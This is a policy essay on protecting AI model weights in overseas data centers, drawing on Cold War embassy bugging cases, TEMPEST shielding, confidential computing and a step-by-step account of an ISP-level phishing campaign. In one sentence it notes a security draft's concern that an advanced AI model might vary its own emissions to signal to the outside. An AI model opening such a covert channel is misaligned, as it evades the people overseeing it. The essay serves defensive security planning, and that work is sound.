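The usual view is that emanations carry too little data to reveal a model's weights, but could reveal the keys. Harris and Harris doubt that public research shows the full danger, and think it plausible that some hostile states can extract weights directly under certain conditions. They blacked out most of the supporting passage. The one example they could share was a live demonstration that reconstructed a small model's architecture from its power use, which is closer to the public research than to theft of a frontier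 model. Owners should protect their keys first, but their designs should allow for better shielding later in case Harris and Harris are right.

### Where shielding makes sense

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's SCIF specifications are partly intended to protect against "compromising emanations," and they include a separate TEMPEST checklist. The usual defense is a continuous metal skin around the room. Doors need metal contacts along every edge, power lines need filters where they enter the room, and fiber replaces copper cable because fiber does not conduct electricity.

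The shielding has to go under the floor and behind the finished walls, so it is far cheaper to include in the original design. Harris and Harris add that designers must keep sensitive equipment a minimum distance from ventilation ducts, and that existing data centers can't be retrofitted to an adequate standard. An owner who leases a finished shell could still build a shielded room inside it, as embassies do, if the floor can bear the weight.

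The cost depends heavily on the size of the space. A room 5 meters square and 3 meters high has 110 square meters of floor, walls and ceiling to cover. A 20-megawatt computing hall might be 100 meters long, 50 meters wide and 8 meters high, with 12,400 square meters to cover, more than 100 times as much.

The openings are an even bigger problem. An open metal duct blocks radio waves only if it is narrow compared with their wavelength. A round duct 60 centimeters across lets through frequencies above about 300 megahertz, including those that Xiao's and Horvath's teams recorded. Builders can fill the duct with a metal honeycomb whose cells are a few millimeters wide, but the fans have to work harder to push air through it. Builders also have to connect every metal cooling pipe electrically to the shield, because signals can travel along the pipe's outer surface. In a hall with hundreds of openings,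 one bad joint could undo much of the shield's benefit.

Thiergart and colleagues require shielding around the area that holds protected information and around individual racks in the Weight Enclaves. The racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, letting through one ten-billionth of the power. Moving a spy's antenna from 6 meters away to 600 kilometers away in open air would weaken the signal by the same amount. The draft also justifies the racks with an unusual concern that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its own emissions to communicate with the outside.

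If the 20-megawatt hall held 200 racks, shielding them individually would take less than 2,000 square meters of metal. But each rack would need its own door, power filters and cooling connections, and technicians would open the doors whenever something broke. Testing a few racks at full power before ordering 200 would be sensible.

Other embassy defenses also work differently in a computing hall and in a small room where staff handle keys:

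| Defense | Computing hall | Small room for keys and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Cheap on a large campus, and enough to defeat the published attacks from outside the fence | Easy, if the room is in the middle of the building |
| Power filters | Large and expensive; the hall's transformers and batteries may already weaken some signals | Small and affordable |
| Soundproofing | Little benefit where nobody discusses secrets | Worth having wherever people talk or type passwords |
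| Ban on wireless devices | Practical, but someone has to check every delivered machine for hidden radios | Easy to enforce at the door |
| Protected cable routes | Needed for every link that leaves the hall | Few cables to protect |

The SL5 draft is stricter than the embassy rules on soundproofing and conduits. It requires soundproofing throughout the protected area, even where nobody discusses secrets, and hardened or alarmed conduits for all traffic from the Weight Enclaves, even when that traffic is encrypted. The conduits are the better use of money because they make it harder for a thief to record encrypted weights and decrypt them later if he gets the key.

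Distance does not help against a receiver hidden above the ceiling or placed behind a shared wall by a neighboring tenant. On a shared campus, the owner should also rent the adjoining rooms or use them for storage.

For most commercial data halls, distance, fiber-optic cabling and filtered power are probably enough to protect the computing floor, at least until someone demonstrates a practical attack on a full rack. The owner can then afford full shielding for the rooms where administrators work and for the machines that store keys. A bug that can't transmit out of a shielded room has to store what it collects until somebody retrieves it, so guards should also check what leaves the room.

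### Searching for devices

The typewriter bugs evaded nearly all the American inspectors' methods. They transmitted in bursts too short for the inspectors' equipment, some of it from the 1950s, to detect. The Soviets set the bugs to transmit in the same band as Soviet television stations and could turn them off remotely when inspectors arrived. They also designed the circuits to suppress the echo that a nonlinear junction detector picks up.

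Maneki says newer receivers, which add up signals over time, might have found the bugs, but only with luck. The typewriter would have had to be in use, with the bug switched on and the receiver tuned to the right band. X-rays worked because they could reveal a bug even when it was not transmitting.

An ordinary search is even harder in a running computing hall, because the hall is full of radio noise and a detector that reacts to semiconductors would react to every server. Inspectors should therefore search the hall before the racks arrive, and photograph and X-ray whatever they can't easily open later. They should then examine equipment one piece at a time in a room with little radio noise, starting with anything that has come back from repair.

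A team can arrive unannounced, empty a small room such as an administrators' office, search it and put everything back within a few days. It can also leave receivers running for weeks to improve its chance of detecting a device that transmits only when somebody types.

Searches will still miss some devices. Searchers in Moscow had years of practice and strong reasons for suspicion, but they X-rayed the wrong part of the typewriter. An owner should ask a second team that does not know the first team's methods to search the most sensitive rooms.

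### What confidential computing protects

Encryption can limit what an undetected device picks up. Confidential computing, a set of features built into some processors, can keep weights encrypted until just before the chips use them. It is mainly meant to protect a customer's data from the company that operates the server.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

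1. The server's main processor creates a protected area whose memory it encrypts. The operator's own software never has the keys.
2. The AI chip starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connection to the main processor. In a system with several AI chips, they encrypt the links between them as well.
3. Both processors produce signed reports of their configuration and software, a process called attestation.
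4. The owner of the weights checks the reports from a distance. The AI chip releases the keys for the session only if they are valid.

A company could keep its decryption key in the United States and send it to Abu Dhabi only after this check. The data center's operator could then run the server without being able to read the weights through ordinary software, and a tap on the cable between two chips would record only encrypted data.

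*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's older H100 encrypts data on its way from the main processor, but leaves the chip's own high-speed memory and its direct links to other H100s unprotected. The Blackwell generation encrypts both. An owner with a mixture of chips should keep the weights of its best models off the older ones.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100, says that the lack of public detail about the design makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the system meets its own goals or would withstand various attacks. A large buyer could ask for a confidential review of the design as a condition of purchase.

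The most serious gap for a data center abroad is physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers do not try to defend against it. Researchers often don't either. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about how a model was built and run, explicitly excludes attackers who tap the memory connections or swap the AI chips. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but much less so in a building where the host government's contractors can reach the racks, because someone who can open a server at night could carry out these attacks.

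Blackwell also relies on the main processor to isolate the AI chip's memory and check its code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. The weights must also be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that control their own memory, detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets in response. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise suggests that current confidential computing is not enough for highly sensitive national security work.

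Confidential computing is still worth using because it forces a thief to attack hardware rather than software, and guards, cameras and locked racks might stop that attack. An owner still needs those guards. Better chips will take time, since designers have to include the protections before manufacturing begins. An owner planning a hall for the end of the decade would need to raise these requirements with chip makers at about the time it hires an architect.

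## Running the building after opening and recovering from a compromise

Keeping every device out of a chancery during construction protects it only until opening day. Cleaners, repair crews and guards then come and go for decades, and some get more time alone in the building than any construction worker did.

### Guards, local staff and repairs

A Soviet caretaker named Sergei lived in the basement of the American ambassador's residence in Moscow and kept his apartment locked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, apparently no American asked him for a key until 1952, after he had spent years using the apartment as a base for planting bugs. Such devices can last a long time. Hyde reported in 1990 that microphones Americans had recently removed from the Leningrad consulate still worked, apparently after decades in place.

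Embassies in hostile countries keep cleared Americans on duty around the clock. A lock or an alarm only delays an intruder, so someone has to be close enough to respond before the intruder finishes. Local employees stay in the open parts of the building unless a cleared American escorts them. Repairs reopen walls and bring in new parts, so the construction rules on labor and materials still apply.

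Local staff can be a weakness even if none of them is a spy. On October 22, 1986, during a round of expulsions, the Soviet government withdrew all 183 local employees from the American missions in Moscow and Leningrad, along with 77 maids, teachers and other private staff, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2007). Hyde counted their departure as a gain for security, but it also showed that a host government can suddenly take away a building's workforce. A data center abroad needs enough of its own people to keep the power and cooling running through a dispute, or at least to shut the hall down safely.

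Hyde also warned about unclassified information. The KGB overheard talk of work schedules and office quarrels in ordinary rooms, which helped it decide whom to recruit. A data center's shift roster and staff complaints would help an intelligence service in the same way, so they should not be on a system that every contractor can read.

### The Marine guards in Moscow

In December 1986 American authorities arrested Clayton Lonetree, a Marine sergeant who had guarded the Moscow embassy. He had given information to the KGB after falling in love with Violetta Seina, a Soviet who had worked as a receptionist at the ambassador's residence. In March 1987 a second guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, told Navy investigators that he and Lonetree had let Soviet agents roam the embassy's most sensitive rooms at night.

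The story was believable partly because the guards had the combinations to all the secure rooms and safes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). If it was true, the KGB had been inside the code room. *Damage Severe in Marine Spy Case* (Wines and Ostrow, 1987) quoted unnamed sources who believed that the Soviets had read virtually all the embassy's coded messages for up to a year and had identified almost every local contact of American intelligence in Moscow.

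Officials closed the Moscow embassy's shielded meeting room, tore out its coding equipment and sent messages to Washington by courier through Frankfurt. These steps and a worldwide investigation of the guards cost more than $100 million, according to TIME's *No Entry*. The State Department also replaced five communications centers in four cities at $5 million each, as TIME's *Fallout from the Scandal* reported. The Moscow embassy went about a year without classified electronic communications.

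Most of the early claims were then withdrawn or contradicted. Bracy retracted his confession, saying investigators had obtained it under duress. In May 1987 the Marine Corps dropped the charges that Lonetree had let Soviet agents in, because the evidence was mainly inadmissible hearsay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marines Drop Some Lonetree Case Charges*. The two men had stood night watch together only twice, both times before Lonetree began working with the KGB. The authorities freed Bracy. That July a New York Times investigation, summarized by the journalists' association IRE, found that Navy investigators had broken their own rules and that the damage was smaller than the government had said.

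The KGB actually learned the names of American intelligence sources in the Soviet Union from two moles in Washington, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Communications Behind Iron Curtain*.

The charges based on Lonetree's own statements held up. In August 1987 a court-martial convicted him on 13 counts, as Stars and Stripes' *Lonetree convicted of spying* (1987) reported. The charges included passing on diagrams of embassy offices and the names of some American intelligence agents. A guard can memorize names and a rough floor plan, but nobody can memorize model weights, as IAPS points out. Searching people for storage devices at the door would therefore be more useful at a data center than at an embassy, although it would not stop anyone from memorizing a password.

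Cutting off coded messages in March 1987 was reasonable, because if the confession was true, every further message gave away secrets. Replacing equipment in several cities before anyone had corroborated the confession is harder to defend. A data center owner can start with cheaper steps, such as refusing to release decryption keys to the suspect hall, and reverse them within hours if the alarm is false. The owner should also keep door and alarm records outside the country, where the site's guards can't change them. Reliable records might have shown quickly whether anyone had opened the embassy's code room at night.

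The Moscow embassy's security problems went beyond its guards. The guards had recorded 137 security violations in the previous year, including open safes and exposed classified papers, according to TIME's *Crawling with Bugs* (1987). Stars and Stripes' *Secret report calls Moscow embassy seedy* (1988) described a secret presidential report that also blamed the ambassador, his staff and officials in Washington. Recording violations does little good if the guards' superiors ignore the reports.

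### Spying through the local internet provider

Russian intelligence no longer needs to enter an embassy to reach its computers. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes a campaign, under way since at least 2024, against foreign embassies in Moscow that used local internet providers. Microsoft calls the hackers Secret Blizzard, and the US government identifies them as part of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The attack worked like this:

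1. A diplomat's computer went online, and the hackers put it behind a page like the login page of a hotel's wireless network.
2. Windows automatically checked whether it had internet access. The hackers redirected that check to their own website, which probably displayed a security error and offered a download to fix it.
3. The download posed as an installer for Kaspersky antivirus software. If the user approved it, it added root certificates, the files that a computer relies on to decide which websites are genuine.
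4. The hackers could then impersonate other websites and read most of the user's browsing, including some login details. The program also created an administrator account with a password that never expired.

Microsoft had never before been able to confirm that the group could operate at the level of internet providers. It thinks the hackers probably used Russia's lawful interception system, which the providers' networks already contain. The Record reports that the security company ESET found a nearly identical campaign in Belarus in 2023, which reached at least four embassies. A Microsoft official told The Record that other governments, such as China and Iran, that have influence over their telecom companies might copy the method.

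A Gulf government with similar influence could try this on a data center's staff. Microsoft recommends sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or using a provider outside the host's control, such as a satellite service. A satellite link could carry the administrators' commands, though a large campus would still send most customer traffic over local fiber. Private fiber needs encryption too. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that dedicated fiber between two data centers is highly vulnerable to methods states already use.

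An infected laptop is still a threat when it connects through an encrypted tunnel. Suppose a chiller technician checks email at a hotel, accepts a fake security update, and plugs the same laptop into a cooling controller the next morning. The technician has then carried malware past the fence, the guards and the shielded walls. The owner should supply technicians' service laptops, keep them on site and block them from the public internet.

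### Maintenance in a building that keeps changing

A chancery's walls and wiring may stay the same for decades, so an inspector can compare a room with old photographs and investigate anything new. This is harder in a computing hall, where something is new every day.

Suppose a hall has 10,000 servers that last five years, and 5 percent of them need a repair each year. Staff would replace 2,000 servers and repair 500 every year, or about seven a day. An attacker who failed to tamper with any of the original servers could try again with the 10,000 replacements delivered over the next five years. Harris and Harris make the same point about power and cooling equipment, which needs a constant supply of new components.

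Controlled shipping and secure storage have to continue for as long as the hall runs valuable models. Flying in an escorted part after each failure would be slow and expensive, so the owner could bring in a few months' worth of spare parts at a time and keep them in the guarded store that the builders used.

Repairs would be safer if vetted staff took failed servers to a separate room for the manufacturer's technicians to work on, so that the technicians never needed to enter the secure zone. Before a server left the zone, staff would have to remove or erase any part that could still hold weights or keys. Manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty, so the purchase contract should let the owner destroy them instead.

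Replacing servers frequently removes any bug planted inside them, but a bug in the cable trays or the floor could remain through three generations of servers.

### Fifteen years of recovery in Moscow

Replacing equipment could not fix the new Moscow chancery, because the bugs were in its structure. The housing and other buildings on the site were finished in 1986, so the unusable chancery stood among occupied apartments.

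The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted to demolish the whole building. It argued in 1987 that the $23 million already spent on the block was no reason to keep spending. Schlesinger recommended replacing only the top three of its eight floors, with new modular steel, and perhaps adding an annex for the most sensitive work. By 1990 Hyde could list estimates for four options:

| Option | Estimated cost |
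|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million |
| Demolish the building and rebuild on the same foundation | $270 million |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million |

Hyde called the estimates unreliable, but they suggest that keeping the building would not have saved much money. Keeping all of it was the most expensive choice because the United States would also have had to pay for a second building. Officials looked for other uses too, but found that converting the block to apartments would cost far more than building new ones and that possible office tenants were not interested.

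Hyde also favored full demolition because he wanted engineers to study the bugs as they took the building apart, so that they could look for similar ones elsewhere. Workers could not blow it up because people lived next door. Opponents considered demolition wasteful. President Reagan chose it in 1988, and the Bush administration reconsidered and chose it again in 1989, but Congress would not fund it. Meanwhile, the State Department spent $35 million renovating the old embassy, where cost overruns left less money for secure conference rooms.

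### Why the KGB's own plans did not help

Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, handed over the bugging plans in December 1991, hoping that the Americans could now finish the building and move in. Robert Strauss, the American ambassador, thought the offer was sincere but replied that people would believe Bakatin had held back a quarter of the bugs.

A list of devices from the side that planted them can help searchers find them, but it can't prove that there are no more. Anyone holding devices back would leave out the best-hidden ones, which searchers were least likely to have found themselves. A match between the list and the searchers' own finds is therefore strong evidence only against random omissions. Suppose searchers had already found 20 devices, and all 20 were on the list. If a quarter of the devices had been left out at random, the chance of such a match would be only about 0.3 percent.

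Bakatin might not have known about every device either. Hardliners accused him of treason for handing over the plans, and some of his own officers could have withheld information from him. To check that the plans were complete, the Americans would have needed the kind of exhaustive search that had already failed. A data center owner would have the same problem if a host government admitted to an operation and supplied a list of altered servers. The list would be useful, but the owner should not put its best weights back in the hall on the basis of the list alone.

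### The new floors and what they cost

Once the 1992 agreement allowed Americans to build with their own materials, the State Department settled on a plan close to Schlesinger's, nicknamed Top Hat. Crews took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow. The fifth floor became a transition to the controlled access area above it. The lower floors kept their Soviet-built frame and were for public business and other nonsensitive work.

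The builders and the architects, Hellmuth, Obata & Kassebaum, had top secret clearances. Workers signed secrecy oaths, and armed American guards escorted materials and furniture into Russia from Finland.

This solution did not require anyone to find every bug. A microphone in a column on a lower floor could still work, but it would mostly pick up visa interviews and similar conversations. The design did not resolve Hyde's worry about office gossip, since people working downstairs would still talk about their colleagues. It also depended on people keeping sensitive conversations upstairs, which Hyde thought was too much to expect of them every day. Still, it was probably the best compromise, because it gave the embassy clean, secure floors without the expense of a second building.

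The embassy had cost more than $370 million by the time it opened in May 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That total apparently includes spending over the project's whole history, while the $240 million that Congress appropriated in the early 1990s was only for the secure rebuilding.

Neither the embassy nor the magazine breaks down the difference of at least $130 million. The $23 million that the Senate committee counted would account for part of it, and years of searches, studies and delays may account for more. The total does not seem to include the full cost of the original complex, because adding that $192 million to the $240 million would give $432 million.

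Demolition began in January 1997. Taking down the old floors and building the new ones took about three years and four months, less than a quarter of the time between the stop order and the opening. The rest went to investigation, arguments in Washington, negotiations with Moscow and design.

### What to do with a compromised data center

An embassy can replace stolen codes, but a company can't do the same for copied weights, so recovery mainly protects the next model. The owner first needs to stop sending new weights and keys to the hall, and can then recover in four main ways.

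The quickest option after a compromise is to move the data hall to less sensitive work. It could run models whose weights are already public, much as the lower floors of the Moscow embassy were used for public business. The owner could then keep earning money from the chips while investigators work out what happened. But customers' questions and files can be valuable to a spy even when the model is not, so the owner would have to tell customers about the risk and exclude those whose work is sensitive.

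If the problem is limited to equipment, the owner can replace it, though this does little good if the person who tampered with it can still enter the building. The cost of replacement depends heavily on timing. Scrapping $1 billion of chips that last five years would waste $400 million of their value after three years, but only $200 million after four. It may make sense to give the hall less sensitive work until the next scheduled replacement.

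If a device is found in the walls or floor, the owner will need to rebuild part of the site. It could strip the key room and control rooms back to the structure, or build new ones elsewhere on the campus, while the other halls keep running. Either option requires the host's permission for workers, materials and inspections, as the original construction did. The 2009 agreement between the United States and China covered renovation and demolition as well as new buildings. A data center agreement should do the same, so that the owner doesn't have to negotiate these terms with a host it has just accused of spying.

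Leaving is the right choice if the host government was responsible for the compromise and still controls the staff, the power and the network. The State Department could not abandon Moscow, but a company can usually serve customers from another country, with some delay. Brookings warns that the cost of relocating could give host governments lasting leverage over the United States. An owner can reduce that leverage by reserving computing capacity elsewhere and agreeing in advance that it can remove its chips. Inspectors should check those chips before anyone uses them with valuable model weights again.

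### Whether an existing data center can be made secure

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI warned against relying on later repairs. He told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the United States could end up with dozens of data centers that are "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary level of security.

Harris and Harris are somewhat less absolute. They conclude that data centers "probably" can't be upgraded to Security Level 5 after construction, and they rule out retrofitting them to adequate TEMPEST standards. But they urge the government to fund trial retrofits, even though some or all may fall short. They suggest starting with one chip or a group of eight, attacking the result, and fixing the faults before building anything larger. They also report that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions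 of the attack that might disable a $2 billion site.

The warning is most convincing for a full computing hall that must resist the most capable governments. The Moscow embassy supports it, since the Americans had to remove the floors they wanted to secure. The owner of a running data center would have to shield hundreds of openings, move ducts and check what lies under the floor, and would probably have to shut down the hall to do so. One security expert told Harris and Harris that even Security Level 4, one level below what such a hall would need, would take at least a year and a half to two years to reach, and that going from there to Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

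It is less convincing for whole sites. An owner can replace the guards, networks, locks and management controllers in an existing building, and can usually add a small shielded room for keys and administrators. The land, power supply and cooling plant keep their value. On a large campus, the owner could build a new secure hall beside the old one and connect it to the same power supply, without the years of land negotiations that American officials feared in Moscow. The old hall would still be useful if it could run public models, but an owner whose business plan depended on keeping secret weights there would have paid for a building that couldn't serve that purpose.

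Much of Gladstone's evidence is anonymous or blacked out, so the trial retrofits would be a good way to find out which faults can't be repaired. An owner in the Gulf could try one in a single small hall before promising customers or the US government that a finished building can be upgraded later.

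## Deciding which AI facilities abroad need which embassy practices

The State Department can't move its Beijing embassy to a friendlier city, because an embassy has to be in the capital of the government it deals with. American officials wrote their strictest building rules for the most hostile capitals. But a data center usually doesn't have to be in any particular country. Its owner can choose the host country and which models to run there before spending anything on cleared welders or escorted cargo.

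### How an AI campus compares with an embassy

Embassies are small and slow to build by the standards of AI companies. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018) reviewed 22 completed embassy and consulate contracts that the State Department had awarded since 2008. Construction took about 36 months on average. The contracts averaged $136 million, excluding site security and project management, which the department budgets for separately.

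The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI campuses through satellite images, official filings and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion, including the chips. The campus is the third-largest AI data center by power that Epoch AI knows of. *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a cost of $37.9 billion for the Abu Dhabi cluster, more than the announced $30 billion. Epoch AI's dates for the Abu Dhabi cluster are less certain, because the latest detailed image of the site is from November 2025.

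Floor area is easiest to find for Frontier, another Stargate campus in Texas. w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) gives 3.7 million square feet in ten buildings on about 1,200 acres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the campus will cost $53 billion. Land clearing began in September 2025, and most of the buildings will probably open in 2027, according to the energy research firm Cleanview.

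| | Cost | Time from the start of work |
|---|---|---|
| Average embassy or consulate in GAO's review | $136 million | About 36 months |
| Beijing embassy | $434 million | 50 months |
| Abilene, 824 megawatts | $31.2 billion | 16 months to the first building, about 29 to the last |
| Stargate UAE, 1,000 megawatts | $37.9 billion (projected) | About 18 months to the first 200 megawatts, about 31 to the last (estimated) |
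| Frontier, 1,400 megawatts | $53 billion (projected) | 10 to 15 months to the first building (planned) |

The Beijing complex has 500,000 square feet, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing. Frontier will be more than seven times as large and cost about 120 times as much. By 2017, the American program to replace unsafe embassies had completed 77 buildings and spent about $24 billion, less than the cost of Abilene alone. GAO reports that in 2020 the State Department estimated that replacing its remaining 160 would cost $58.3 billion and take 25 to 30 years. Frontier's developer hopes to spend nearly that much in about two years.

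Security accounts for only part of why embassies take longer to build than AI data centers. Many embassies also have custom designs, and some are in cities with few suppliers, while an AI developer builds the same data hall repeatedly.

### What a delay costs

Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of what a company spends on an AI data center, according to Bank of America figures cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Security rules that raise the price of construction materials and labor therefore have a modest effect on the total, and a late opening matters more.

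Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States over 12 years. They estimate that the site would be worth about $10 billion, and that a one-year delay would reduce that value by $550 million and a three-month delay by $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site would cost $441 million, less than the one-year delay.

These losses are smaller than one might expect for a site that could earn nearly $200 million a month. A late opening mostly postpones revenue, and in the model the owner also buys the chips later. An owner who already had the chips would lose more.

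### Four ways to build the same campus

Suppose a company plans a one-gigawatt campus in a Gulf state, with ten halls of 100 megawatts each. At the price Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE, the campus would cost about $38 billion, including about $7.6 billion for buildings, power and cooling. The company wants to run its best models in one hall. The table gives rough estimates for four ways to build the campus, using the American figures for the cost of delay.

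| | Extra building cost | Value lost | Delay | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy rules for the whole campus | $3.8 billion | $5.5 billion | At least a year for every hall | Insiders, hacking, court orders and drones |
| Embassy rules for one secure hall | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | Up to a year for that hall | The same, plus sabotage of shared power and cooling |
| Ordinary construction with encrypted inference | Little | $0.2 billion per hall for each 1 percent of revenue lost | Little | Someone opening a server |
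| No valuable weights | None | Whatever customers would have paid extra for the best models | None | Theft of chips or customers' data, and misuse of the site |

Applying embassy rules to the whole campus would give the most protection. The owner could run its best models in any hall, and a spy could not easily use an ordinary hall to reach a sensitive one. The estimate assumes a one-year delay and that buildings, power and cooling would cost 50% more, including the $2 billion that wages for 5,000 cleared Americans might add.

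That estimate of the delay is probably too low because so few companies do this work. The $7.6 billion for buildings, power and cooling is more than three years of the State Department's budget for new embassies. Three of the five embassy contractors that GAO interviewed said they were unlikely to take on future projects.

A host can also stop the work by holding up cargo. Sudan held containers of materials for the new American embassy in Khartoum, which halted the project and led to the termination of the original 2005 contract. The cost of the replacement contract rose from $49 million to $82 million, partly for the same reason. The cost of the contract for a new consulate in Dubai, awarded in the same fiscal year, rose by less than 1 percent. The Emirati government would probably be an easier host than Sudan's was, but a campus that needs controlled shipments for all ten halls gives any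 host many more chances to delay the work.

Applying embassy rules to only one hall would be far more practical. At Frontier's density, a 100-megawatt hall would have about 260,000 square feet, roughly half the size of the Beijing complex. The State Department has managed projects of that size in a harder location. The estimate doubles the hall's share of the cost of buildings, power and cooling to allow for cleared labor, controlled shipping and some shielding.

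The owner could avoid much of the delay by opening the secure hall last. At Abilene, the last buildings opened about 13 months after the first. If the owner starts recruiting the crew and ordering equipment at the start, the secure hall could take a year longer than the others without holding up the campus. Most of the uncleared construction workers next door would also have left before the valuable weights arrived. But customers who want the best models would have to wait.

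The secure hall would still depend on the rest of the campus. A tampered transformer elsewhere on the site could cut its power. The host country's courts would also have the same authority over the secure hall as over any other hall.

With encrypted inference, the owner would build all ten halls normally and rely on confidential computing to protect the weights. War on the Rocks recommends a version of this for Gulf sites that ties the weights to protected hardware and logs every access so that American auditors can review it. The weights would still be most vulnerable to a physical attack by someone who can open a server.

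Encryption may also cost more than it appears to. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data center's value. If a drop in revenue lowers the value at the same rate, a hall that serves 1 percent fewer customers because encryption slows its chips would lose about $170 million in value. A slowdown of a little over 3 percent would cost as much as opening the hall a year late. The owner should therefore measure the slowdown on its own models before choosing encryption to save money.

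The owner can improve encrypted inference whenever it replaces the chips, but the floor slab stays as it was built. An owner who expects much better chips in a few years could build the small rooms for keys and administrators to embassy standards now, and hold back its best models until those chips arrive.

Keeping valuable weights out of the country protects them from anything that might happen on the site. The campus could instead run open models, whose weights anyone can download, and older models that the company would not much mind losing. Some risks don't involve weights, and walls and cleared electricians don't address them. Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that a host country could smuggle chips to China, rent computing power to Chinese companies or train models for them.

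The main danger is that the owner will relax the policy when customers ask for the newest model and the sales team wants to provide it from a hall that wasn't built to protect it. The owner should decide in advance who may approve a new model for the site and what test the model must pass. One reasonable test is whether open models can already do about as much, because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weights.

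### When a secure hall is worth the money

The secure hall would cost about $1.3 billion in extra construction and lost value. By the same model, it would recover that cost if access to the best AI models raised its revenue by about 8 percent. Customers may well pay that much more for a better AI model, although the company could serve many of them from the United States instead.

A company that would send its best weights abroad in any case must instead decide whether to protect them. If their theft would cost it $10 billion, the secure hall would have to lower the chance of theft by at least 13 percentage points to justify its cost. Nobody outside government can say with confidence whether it would do that. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on people outside the company, for example if a hostile government used the model for cyberattacks. A company that counts only its own losses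 will tend to spend too little on security, which is the best argument for making security a condition of chip licenses.

Putting the secure hall somewhere else may be cheaper. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE has a 3.5 percent advantage over the United States before allowing for the war, mainly because projects there move quickly. For a 100-megawatt hall, that advantage is worth about $350 million, roughly a quarter of the extra cost of securing it. A hall in the United States would need protection too, but vetting the workers and shipping the materials would be much easier.

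This argument is weaker if the company can't get electricity at home. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the model's ranking of ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. But Finland and Canada are NATO allies, so a power shortage at home is not by itself a reason to choose the Gulf.

### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon

None of these four ways of building would stop a missile. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from the fire suppression systems did more damage. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were there to keep out intruders.

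The disruption looked limited at first. Amazon groups its data centers into availability zones and puts at least three zones in each region, so that other data centers can take over when one fails. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame, told Chan that losing a single data center would hardly matter, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

Amazon's final assessment, in September, was much worse. Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The loss was permanent (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud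 facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

A company that serves a model from abroad can keep a copy of the weights at home, so in a drone strike it would lose chips, revenue and perhaps customers' files, but not the model. An attack could also help a thief, because firefighters and repair crews would enter the damaged hall while the guards were sheltering and the alarms were down. The owner needs a way to erase the decryption keys within seconds from another country, and should treat every server in the hall as suspect afterwards.

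Secrecy offers little protection from attack. In April, Iran's military released a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate UAE construction site. According to The Straits Times, two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted Amazon's Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that was true, an enemy has more reason to attack a data center that takes on military customers.

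The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling, drone interceptors and jamming equipment. It may put its most sensitive data inside mountains. Brookings warns that such measures are expensive and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks or an attack on the power supply.

Some of these defenses would also complicate protection against spies. Drone detectors and jammers are radio equipment, and the host's armed forces would probably operate them close to the halls, which would give the host a good excuse to put antennas there. The owner could ask to inspect the equipment, or keep it away from the rooms where staff handle keys. Building in a tunnel would leave few entrances to guard, but excavation crews would have to work there for months, and the lining would cover rock that inspectors could not easily examine again.

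War also raises the price of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of coverage cost $5 million after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. In their long-war scenario, they assume annual premiums of 1 percent of the capital cost, or $380 million for a $38 billion campus. Two years of premiums would cost as much as the extra building work for the secure hall. They estimate that a long war would leave a UAE data center worth 7.8 percent less than an American one.

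### What to take from the embassy setback rule

The 100-foot setback that Congress required of new embassies in 1999 is meant to protect them from truck bombs. The force of a blast falls quickly with distance, so the setback gives the building a better chance of surviving a bomb at the fence.

On a square ten-acre embassy site, the strip covers slightly more than half the land. The same strip would cover about 5 or 6 percent of Frontier's 1,200 acres if that site were square. A data center owner could therefore adopt the rule at almost no cost, and should apply it to transformers and cooling plants as well as to the data halls.

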